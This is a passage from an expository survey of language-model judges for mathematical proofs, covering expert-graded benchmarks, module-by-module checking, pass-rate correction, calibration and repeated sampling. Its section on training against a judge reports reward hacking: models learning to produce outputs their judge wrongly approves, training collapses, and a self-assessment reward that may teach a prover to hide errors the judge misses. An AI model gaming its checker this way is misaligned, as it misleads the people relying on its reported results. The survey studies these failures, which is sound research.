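The labels also depend on where the line between an omission and an error is drawn. Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a proof whose only fault is a sign error counts as flawed. A judge that passes it has made a false acceptance by this standard, though many mathematicians would pass it too.

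Models that write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting flawed ones. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between these two abilities was 0.78, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, as it wrote proofs well but accepted most of the flawed ones. However, the better writers also tended to reject more correct proofs (the correlation with accepting correct proofs was −0.49), so writing ability had little relation to the overall judging score. These correlations are rough because they come from 11 models, several of them from the same families.

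A model can miss errors in others' proofs that it rarely makes in its own. Only two of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an unfinished argument, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a judge had them.

Training can reduce both kinds of mistake. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 52% to 67%, and rewarding good reasons as well raised it to 72%. Both versions also rejected more correct proofs than the original model did, so the team added to the training data about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The resulting judge accepted 81% of the correct proofs and rejected 77% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and rejected 80%.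 A small model with specialised training may therefore be a better judge than a much larger general one, at least on proofs like those in its training data.

### Human standards vary by subject

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human experts in ten areas of university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows for minor gaps in the exposition.

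The judges graded every proof under two rubrics. The expert rubric accepts any sound argument and lets the author skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course-specific rubric follows the standards of an undergraduate class, so a proof loses points for using an advanced result, such as the residue theorem, without deriving it. The human experts used only the expert rubric.

The pass rates of three judges show why it isn't enough to compare a judge's average strictness with that of humans.

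| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, but partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed and accepted 39.6% of the ones they had failed:

0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

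DeepSeek-V3 passed two in five flawed proofs, but a team that checked only the pass rate would have thought it was a good judge.

The judges' bias depended on the subject, so a judge that does well in one subject may be too harsh or too generous in another. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 above. DeepSeek-V3's average was at most 0.20 above the experts' in any subject, and Claude Opus 4.5's was at most 0.18 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were on average 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard steps in complex analysis calculations without comment, while the models give lower scores when those steps aren't written out.

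Changing the rubric barely affected how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts', with a correlation of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. If it had followed the course-specific rubric closely, its scores should have agreed less with the experts', who were using different rules. Naik and colleagues found that the prompt matters more than the model, but their prompts changed how the judge checked a proof. The two rubrics mostly changed what it should accept, which may explain the different result.

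GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts across more subjects than any other judge, but it had written the first drafts of the rubrics. Human experts revised these drafts, and the team found almost no tendency for judges to favour proofs by models from their own family. Even an impartial judge, however, can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. The judges are also old by now, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

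### Refereeing unpublished research

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round that ran from March to June 2026. The round tested systems that write proofs, but it also produced recent research-level proofs with detailed expert reports, which are needed to test judges.

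The organisers chose ten problems, each with a proof by its contributor that ran to at most eight pages and had never been public. They first tried the problems on several leading models, using settings that stopped the providers from storing the data, and none of the models solved any of them. They then ran four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call existing models many times) from academic teams. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One system lost an answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

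Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written them. Their options were "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. If a referee was unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions, the organisers asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the result. If so, the revision was minor. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

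Even specialists found it hard to tell an omission from a gap. One solution to a problem about matroids relied on an unproved claim that the referees thought was probably true. They spent a long time on it, agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. In a solution to another problem, a referee questioned a step that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

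The solutions tended to explain routine parts in great detail and the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a citation that didn't support it. A judge that treats detail as a sign of rigour will therefore tend to be misled about the most important step.

Later systems make fewer errors. First Proof (2026) reports that the best of five systems solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch, from October 2026. The organisers introduced negative scores for incorrect answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness, and advises against combining the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. The second batch is still useful for testing judges because it contains more flawed proofs, but the errors of newer systems may be harder to find.

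### Checking a proof one module at a time

Formal proofs are easy to check partly because they consist of separate units with explicit assumptions and conclusions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to get some of this benefit in ordinary language. A model rewrites a proof as a series of self-contained modules, then checks each one separately.

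They illustrate the method with a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO. An early lemma shows that a certain set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma relies on the stronger claim that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, as if the early lemma had proved it. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The two lemmas are far enough apart that a reader could easily miss the change.

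**Rewriting.** The model rewrites the solution as modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion, the argument that connects them and any other results it uses. The modules may not depend on one another in a circle. The model is told not to repair the proof, because a repair could remove an error before the proof is checked. Another call to the model compares the modules with the original and sends back any that don't match.

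**Checking.** The model then examines each module in a separate call. The call includes the module's premises, conclusion and argument, along with the statements, but not the proofs, of the results the module uses. The model treats those results as true and checks whether the argument applies them correctly. In the example, the weaker statement about d and −d now appears next to an argument that needs all the signs to match, and the model flags the mismatch.

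The next component, called a calibrator, reviews the objections and sets how strict the final verdict should be. Its name does not refer to calibration in the sense of how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. It compares every objection with the original proof, since the rewriting may have dropped a line or introduced a mistake. In one of the team's tests, on solutions from First Proof, it could dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original that answered it.

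**Repeating.** The whole process can run several times, and the final report includes every error that any run found.

The main theoretical argument for the method is that each check stays short however long the proof is. Suppose that the parts of a module have at most L characters each and that modules are nested at most D levels deep. A module can use at most L other results, because naming each one takes at least one character. The text needed for one check then has a length of at most roughly

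L × (L + D + 1)

The number of modules doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer proof needs more checks but not longer ones. This should help because language models tend to do worse on long inputs. The formula doesn't guarantee that any check is correct, or that the rewritten proof is faithful to the original.

To test which parts of the method matter, Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini throughout on Pandit and colleagues' 200 competition solutions. The full method and a plain judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs, but the full method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. Without the calibrator's review of the objections, it did worse than the plain judge. Judging the original steps one by one, without rewriting them, took about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the plain judge found in one call. The benefit therefore seems to come from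 stating the premises explicitly, and not just from dividing the work into small pieces.

### Errors that authors corrected in their own papers

Barkallah and colleagues tested judges on 100 mathematics research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The papers came from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. To find them, the team searched the notes that authors attach to new versions for mentions of a corrected lemma, theorem or proposition, had a model filter the results, and checked the remaining papers by hand. The judges received the uncorrected versions, which contain 109 known errors. These range from a miscalculation that left the main results unchanged to a mistake that left the author unsure whether the main result was true.

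After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both the plain judge and the module-by-module method had missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The module-by-module method found somewhat more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. It also did better with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers. But eight runs on all 100 papers cost $772 with the modules and $76 with the plain judge.

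Both methods also reported several errors per paper that weren't on the list. Some of these may be real, because the list includes only errors that someone noticed and the author mentioned in a note. The test therefore can't show how many of the reported errors were false alarms. It also can't show how well judges find errors that no mathematician has noticed yet, which are the ones an automatic check would be most useful for.

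The labels give the location of each error but don't describe it. If the author corrected Theorem 1, a judge gets credit for any objection to Theorem 1 or to a step in its proof, even if the objection describes a different problem. When Barkallah and colleagues gave credit only for naming the theorem itself, the advantage of the module-by-module method grew. This suggests that the looser rule didn't create the advantage, but under both rules a judge can get credit without identifying the actual error.

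### Sixteen refereed proofs

The referee reports from First Proof do explain what is wrong, so Barkallah and colleagues used them to build a second test. They dropped one system whose solutions contained many errors and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged overlapping complaints from the reports into a list of 24 errors.

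The test ran both methods on GPT-5.5, with web search to check definitions and cited theorems. An extra step checked whether the solution proved the statement in the problem. Research proofs can fail this check, as one First Proof solution did by proving a weaker theorem than the one the problem asked for.

In a single run, the module-by-module method found 66% of the errors and the plain judge found 54%. About three quarters of each method's objections matched an error on the list. With more runs, the module-by-module method found 71% of the errors, but the plain judge still found about 54%, so it seems to have kept missing the same ones.

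The gap between 66% and 54% is only about three of the 24 errors. Three correct proofs are far too few to measure how often either method rejects sound work. Leaving out the solutions on which the referees disagreed probably made the test easier, since it removed borderline cases.

The three remaining systems all ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 was checking proofs from a closely related model. This may have made some errors harder for it to find, but Barkallah and colleagues didn't have a model from another family judge these proofs.

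### Deciding whether a judge found the right error

GPT-5.5 also decided whether each objection matched an error on the list. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches credited to the module-by-module method and agreed with six. If a quarter of all the method's matches were wrong, its recall (the share of known errors it finds) would be about 50% rather than 66%. The plain judge's matches may be equally unreliable, but the team doesn't report checking any. Eight matches are too few to estimate the error rate well, though they show that mistakes in the matching could be as large as the difference between the two methods.

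Kong and colleagues' 96.7% agreement suggests that matching can be reliable when reviewers have labelled the faulty steps and explained what is wrong with each. Matching is harder when the expert's complaint and the judge's objection are both free text, because they can concern the same passage without identifying the same error.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv that avoids some of this difficulty. Each problem is a request to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted, such as a disproved conjecture. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to classify the response, for example as a claimed proof or as a refusal to accept the statement. Its classifications matched a human's on 95 of 100 responses.

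BrokenArXiv tests the models that write proofs, but it also produces many flawed research-level proofs that could help to test judges, and no expert would have to confirm that each one is wrong. However, a judge could reject such a proof on the grounds that the statement is false, without finding the faulty step, and an expert would still have to find that step before anyone could score the judge's reasons.

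## Working out how much a passing verdict is worth

Tests on expert-graded proofs measure how often a judge accepts correct proofs and how often it accepts flawed ones. Someone whose proof has just passed wants to know the chance that it is correct. That chance depends on those two rates and on the base rate, the share of submitted proofs that are correct.

### From error rates to the chance that a proof is correct

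Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. If it reads 1,000 proofs and half of them are correct, it passes 450 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones. A proof that passes therefore has an 82% chance of being correct (450 out of 550).

Now suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, reads 1,000 attempted proofs for much harder problems, and only one in twenty is correct. It passes 45 of the 50 correct proofs and 190 of the 950 flawed ones, so only 45 of the 235 proofs it passes, or 19%, are correct.

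Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

chance that a passing proof is correct = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of correct proofs the judge accepts, and f is the share of flawed proofs it accepts. The table compares this judge with a stricter one that accepts only 5% of flawed proofs, the rate GPT-5.2 reached on one set of competition proofs.

| Share of proofs that are correct | Passing proofs that are correct, if f = 20% | Passing proofs that are correct, if f = 5% |
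|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 95% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% |
| 5% | 19% | 49% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |

A pass multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by s ÷ f, which is 4.5 for the first judge. If that judge accepted every correct proof, the factor would rise only to 5. Halving its false acceptances would double the factor to 9. False acceptances therefore matter much more than false rejections to anyone who relies on passes.

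Real judges show the same effect. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen3 model judge 204 competition proofs, few of which were correct. With one prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, but the model then accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

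Training the model as a judge raised the first figure from 23% to 54%. The team then tested it on a set of solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. Of the solutions it passed, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% afterwards, a difference within the normal variation between runs. But the share of right answers it passed fell from 67% to 17%. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect, though, that the judge mainly learned to reject proofs with visible faults of style, such as missing justifications, and didn't get better at following the mathematics.

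The base rate is usually unknown, and it varies with the author and the subject. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which has 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, an automatic verifier accepted 18.1% of the proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and about 2% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. A pass for Claude deserves much more suspicion, because if the verifier accepted just 2% of flawed proofs, those mistakes could account for all of Claude's passes.

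### Correcting a pass rate

Judges' mistakes also distort pass rates, which are what most benchmarks report. The expected pass rate p is the sum of the correct proofs that pass and the flawed ones that pass:

p = b × s + (1 − b) × f

Solving this for b gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

b = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

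If the judge in the example passes 40% of a batch, the estimated share of correct proofs is (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. As a check, if 286 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge passes 257 of those and 143 of the 714 flawed ones, which makes 400, or 40%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw pass rate overstates a low true share and understates a high one. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share is f ÷ (f + 1 − s), which is two thirds for this judge. A model that proves 95% of its theorems would get a pass rate of only 86.5%.

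To use the formula, one needs s and f, so experts have to label some proofs that the judge has also graded. The correct ones give an estimate of s and the flawed ones an estimate of f. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty, which in simplified form is

variance of the estimate = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + b² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

where n is the number of proofs in the batch, m₀ is the number of labelled flawed proofs and m₁ the number of labelled correct ones. With a batch of 500 and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate of 29% comes with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 18% to 39%. That is wide for 200 expert labels. In this example the flawed proofs contribute most of the uncertainty that comes from the labels, so it would be better to label about three flawed proofs for every correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small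 pilot sample first, perhaps ten of each kind, to find the best split.

Papers still publish uncorrected pass rates. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's models attempt 200 conjectures from recent papers. The models produced 125 proofs and counterexamples, and new instances of the same models passed 84% of them. Jenne and colleagues looked for obvious problems in the reviews but left expert checking to others, and they don't present the 84% as a success rate.

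The share of correct proofs implied by an 84% pass rate depends heavily on the judge's error rates. With the example judge's rates, the estimate is 91%. With the rates that Kong and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 62% of their deliberately difficult flawed proofs, it is 64%. With their rates for GPT-5.5, it is 110%, an impossible figure that can arise by chance or because the judge's error rates are different on the new proofs. In the last of the three rounds, GPT-6 Astra Pro passed all 17 of its own resolutions. They may all be correct, or the model may have missed the same errors when reviewing them as when writing them.

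### When error rates don't transfer

The correction still works if the share of correct proofs differs between the labelled set and the batch. But it assumes that the judge accepts the same share of flawed proofs in both, which is often false when the proofs come from different authors.

Suppose model A proves 30% of its theorems correctly and model B proves 25%. The judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs from both, but it accepts 20% of A's flawed proofs and 35% of B's, because B writes more persuasively. The pass rates are 41% for A and 49% for B. Correcting both with error rates measured on A's proofs gives 30% for A and 41% for B. The weaker model seems to be ahead by 11 points, and its lead looks trustworthy because the pass rates have been corrected.

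Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, on multiple-choice questions. The correction divides by s − f, known as Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A low index therefore magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. In mathematics, Google's Gemma 4 31B had an index of 0.64 when judging one model's answers and 0.67 when judging another's. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model before comparing corrected scores, which requires some of the labelling that sharing the error rates would have saved.

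Judges can also favour the stronger model's answer even when it is wrong. Stephan and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers to mathematics problems. When only the weaker model's answer was right, the judges often chose it less than 20% of the time. Overall, the judges were more accurate when the models that wrote the answers were better, partly because the judges were very good at recognising pairs in which both answers were right. These judges date from 2024, and they compared two answers instead of grading a single proof. If judges of single proofs have the same bias, error rates measured on a weaker model's flawed proofs will understate how often they accept flawed proofs from a stronger one.

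### How many labels a judge can save

A judge could still reduce the number of proofs experts have to read, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out by how much.

They consider a team that has expert labels for a small random sample and cheap verdicts from a judge for as many items as it likes. The team averages the verdicts over the large set, then uses the labelled sample to estimate how far the judge is off on average and subtracts the difference. With the best weighting of the two sources, each expert label is worth at most

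1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better in this setting. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2. A judge that is no better than the model it judges can therefore save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

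If a model is right 90% of the time, ten answers in a hundred are wrong. A judge that is also right 90% of the time misjudges ten in a hundred, as many as there are wrong answers to find. It could reach 90% by accepting every answer, which would not reduce the number of labels needed.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can do better, though often not by much. When half of the proofs are correct, the example judge is right 85% of the time, and one label combined with its verdicts is worth about two labels without them. When only one proof in twenty is correct, one label is worth 1.15, so the judge saves about 13% of the labels.

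Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on general-knowledge questions and chat responses, and the results fit the theory. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit can be higher if checking is much easier than solving, or if a developer trains a specialised judge. The limit also applies only to estimating a model's overall score. A judge that barely helps with that estimate can still help an author by pointing out a real error.

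### Calibration

Judges can also output a confidence level with each verdict. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. With a well-calibrated judge, a team could accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes.

To measure calibration, one sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence and works out how many in each group were right. Here is an imaginary judge with 100 verdicts:

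| Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 30 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 10 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

Plotting the third column against the second gives a reliability curve. A perfectly calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's curve runs below it. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

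0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 11 points

This number depends somewhat on the grouping. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), which tests a model that checks factual claims, reports an error of 9.9 points with ten groups and 10.7 with fifteen. The curve comparing predicted probabilities with actual rates is more informative. When the model gave claims a 5% probability of being supported, 29% of them were, so its rejections were much less reliable than they looked.

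A low calibration error also doesn't mean the confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that is right 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. For the judge in the first example, 82% is the right confidence in a pass when half of the proofs are correct. If it still reports 82% when only one proof in twenty is correct, it is overconfident by 63 percentage points. A judge calibrated on a balanced test set may therefore be badly calibrated on research problems.

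### How good judges' stated confidence is

There is little direct evidence on how well judges' stated confidence matches their accuracy on proofs. The closest studies ask models how confident they are in their own work. *TCSAlgBench* compares models' confidence in their own proofs with an external verifier's decisions, using root-mean-square calibration error. The error was 17 to 19 points for GPT-5.5 and 4 to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how long they reasoned. For Claude Opus 4.8 it was only about 2, but the verifier accepted about 2% of Claude's proofs, so Claude could have scored this well by reporting very low confidence every time. *TCSAlgBench* also concludes that the low error doesn't show Claude could identify its few accepted proofs.

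*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses proofs that a program can check, so the labels are not in doubt. When models filled in missing steps in algebraic proofs, many were badly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn against simply accepting answers above a confidence threshold. Models also often made inferences in their own proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

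Studies of judges in other fields have found similar results. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking the model for its confidence gave better calibration than the other methods tested, but its ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. Larger models graded more accurately but were not consistently better calibrated.

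An alternative is to use the probability that the model assigned to the words of its verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities exceed 0.999 for judges that answer in a fixed format, so they barely distinguish one verdict from another. For three Qwen3.5 models, a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 32–49% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A score based on the judge's written reasoning, such as whether its individual checks support the verdict, ranked the right verdict higher 56–70% of the time. This is better than chance but too weak to rely on alone.

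### Why repeating the question doesn't settle it

People sometimes run a judge on the same question many times and treat the share of passes as its confidence. This can fail. In an example from Ospanov and colleagues, a judge gave one olympiad solution 7 out of 7 in all 16 runs, but the human grade was 5, so no average or majority vote over these runs could have recovered it. One of the 16 reports mentioned that an index was off by one but classed it as a typographical error.

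A judge can be perfectly consistent because it makes the same mistake each time. Suppose two judges both accept 20% of flawed proofs. The first has a random one-in-five chance of accepting any flawed proof on each run. Five independent runs would all pass such a proof only 0.03% of the time, so five passes are strong evidence that a proof is sound. The second always accepts the same fifth of flawed proofs and always rejects the rest, so repeat passes add no evidence to the first. Running each judge only once per proof can't show which kind it is, because both accept flawed proofs at the same rate.

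Most real judges probably fall between the two. Treating Ospanov and colleagues' 16 top grades as independent passes from the example judge would multiply the odds by 4.5 for each grade, turning even odds into about 28 billion to one. Voting can also make a wrong verdict more likely. If a judge accepts a particular flawed proof 60% of the time, a majority of 25 runs accepts it 85% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that majority voting could amplify systematic mistakes in this way when models checked step-by-step solutions of linear equations.

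We need expert labels to measure how much confidence a repeated verdict justifies, because the repetitions alone don't show how often the verdict is right. If experts confirm 95% of the proofs that pass 16 times out of 16, then 16 passes justify 95% confidence in a similar proof.

### Choosing among many attempts

A model that can write one proof can easily write 32, and a judge can then pick one that passes. If all 32 are flawed and the judge accepts each with an independent probability of 20%, the chance that at least one passes is

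1 − 0.8³² = 99.9%

On average, about six of the flawed proofs pass. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the model can solve the problem, because a model that can't solve it would have got a pass too. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flawed proof passes is still 28%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge would have to accept fewer than one flawed proof in 600.

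Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, since the model may repeat the same mistake. This lowers the chance that at least one flawed attempt passes, but if the judge misses the mistake, many attempts may pass, and a large number of passes can be falsely reassuring. Anyone who reports a passing proof should say how many attempts came before it.

A stricter stopping rule can make selection much safer. Shao and colleagues had DeepSeekMath-V2 write 64 proofs of each competition problem and check each proof 64 times. The model then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, with up to 512 new proofs per round, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians assessed the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions. The proofs of the solved problems had all passed all 64 checks.

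Random oversights rarely survive 64 checks, but searching through thousands of proofs is also an efficient way to find one with an error that the judge never notices. The mathematicians read the proofs and found that this hadn't happened with those 20 problems. For an open problem, with no known solution for comparison, people would have to audit the accepted proofs in the same way.

### Training a model against a judge

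In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the checker is a language model, its mistakes affect what the trained model learns. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of this problem in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and concluded that the type of mistake matters more than how often mistakes occur.

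Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. They shrink the average difference in reward between a correct and a flawed answer from 1 to s − f, the same index used to correct pass rates. This is 0.7 for the example judge, so the model still learns in the right direction. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% without the reversals. But a Llama model's training collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, so other models may tolerate much less.

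A judge's mistakes are far more dangerous when the model being trained can learn to trigger them. If the judge wrongly accepts answers with some feature, training rewards that feature until it dominates. In one experiment, which deliberately built such a weakness into a checker for arithmetic problems, the share of right answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a sound checker. This can also happen when the judge is an ordinary language model. In another experiment, five out of ten training runs collapsed after the model started producing outputs that its judge wrongly approved. In such cases, the judge's initial false acceptance rate is a poor guide, because a rare mistake can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

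Judges may also get worse without such exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, where the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. That study didn't train the models against the judge, so it is a plausible guess, not a finding, that training has the same effect.

The known remedies only partly work. Retraining a judge on the outputs that fooled it prevented collapse in one set of experiments, but a new search found other outputs that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Alternating the judge with a fully reliable checker also helped, but preventing collapse required using the reliable checker at every second step. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and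 Joshi recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from its own judge

Shao and colleagues' system is the most detailed public example of training a proof writer against a judge. The judge scored proofs that experts had already scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two scores. Shao and colleagues multiplied this reward by a meta-verifier's score for the quality of the judge's report, which discouraged the judge from inventing faults. The average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate.

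The proof writer had to produce a proof and an honest assessment of it. Without special training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws. The team therefore used a reward that, leaving aside a requirement about format, was

0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of its reasons)

If the judge gives a proof 0 and the writer admits the fatal error with sound reasons, the writer earns 0.24. If the writer instead claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. The writer therefore earns more by being honest when it can't find a proof.

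However, "accuracy" here means agreement with the judge. If the judge misses an error, a writer that also misses it can earn the full reward of 1, while a writer that correctly reports it loses points. The scheme therefore encourages the writer to be honest about errors the judge catches, but may teach it to ignore the rest.

The same issue affects one of DeepSeekMath-V2's published results. It outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, but the team's own final judge graded the proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that judge and the other two models hadn't, so some of its lead may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Human experts assessed its proofs for the competition problems and for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, so those results are better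 evidence that it had learned to write correct proofs.

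## Checking the theorems a proof quotes

Research proofs rely on theorems quoted from other work. If an author misquotes one, the proof can fail even if every later step is valid. A judge that is given only the proof may miss the error because it doesn't have the original theorem to compare with the quotation.

### A theorem with two conditions missing

A continuous map sends nearby points to nearby points, and a bijection pairs each point of one space with exactly one point of another. A homeomorphism is a continuous bijection whose inverse is also continuous. A standard theorem in topology often makes it unnecessary to check the inverse:

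If f is a continuous bijection from a compact space to a Hausdorff space, then f is a homeomorphism.

A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, which is true of every set in ordinary space.

It is easy to shorten the theorem to "a continuous bijection is a homeomorphism", which is false. Suppose a model uses the short version in this proof:

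1. The map f(t) = (cos 2πt, sin 2πt) wraps the half-open interval [0, 1), which contains 0 but not 1, exactly once around the circle. It is a continuous bijection.
2. A continuous bijection is a homeomorphism, so the inverse of f is continuous.
3. The circle is compact.
4. Continuous maps send compact spaces to compact spaces. The inverse of f sends the circle onto [0, 1), so [0, 1) is compact.

The conclusion is false, because the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … get ever closer to 1, which isn't in the interval. But steps 1 and 3 are true, step 4 correctly applies a true theorem, and the inference in step 2 is valid if one accepts the quoted statement. The inverse of f is not continuous, because two points of the circle just above and just below (1, 0) are close together, but one comes from a t near 0 and the other from a t near 1.

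The same misquotation would not invalidate a proof about a map from the closed interval [0, 1] to a curve, because [0, 1] is compact and the missing conditions hold anyway. A check therefore has to establish the theorem's correct statement and whether its conditions hold where the proof uses it.

### Five ways to misquote a theorem

The solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues had specialists referee for First Proof's second batch include examples of each type.

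| What goes wrong | In the topology example | In First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The result doesn't exist | "By the bijection rigidity theorem, f is a homeomorphism" | A "quoted theorem" that amounts to the problem itself |
| The source doesn't contain it | A reference to a textbook chapter that never mentions the theorem | Two lemmas in probability that are absent from the cited papers |
| A condition is missing | "A continuous bijection is a homeomorphism" | A fact about matroids that the cited paper proves only in a special case |
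| The conclusion is too strong | "A continuous bijection from [−1, 1] to itself has a differentiable inverse" | A property that holds "almost everywhere", quoted as holding "everywhere" |
| The theorem concerns other objects | "A bijective homomorphism is an isomorphism", which is true of groups, applied to spaces | A theorem about Möbius bands that keep their lengths, applied to maps that change lengths |

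The fourth example fails for the map x³, whose inverse has a vertical tangent at 0.

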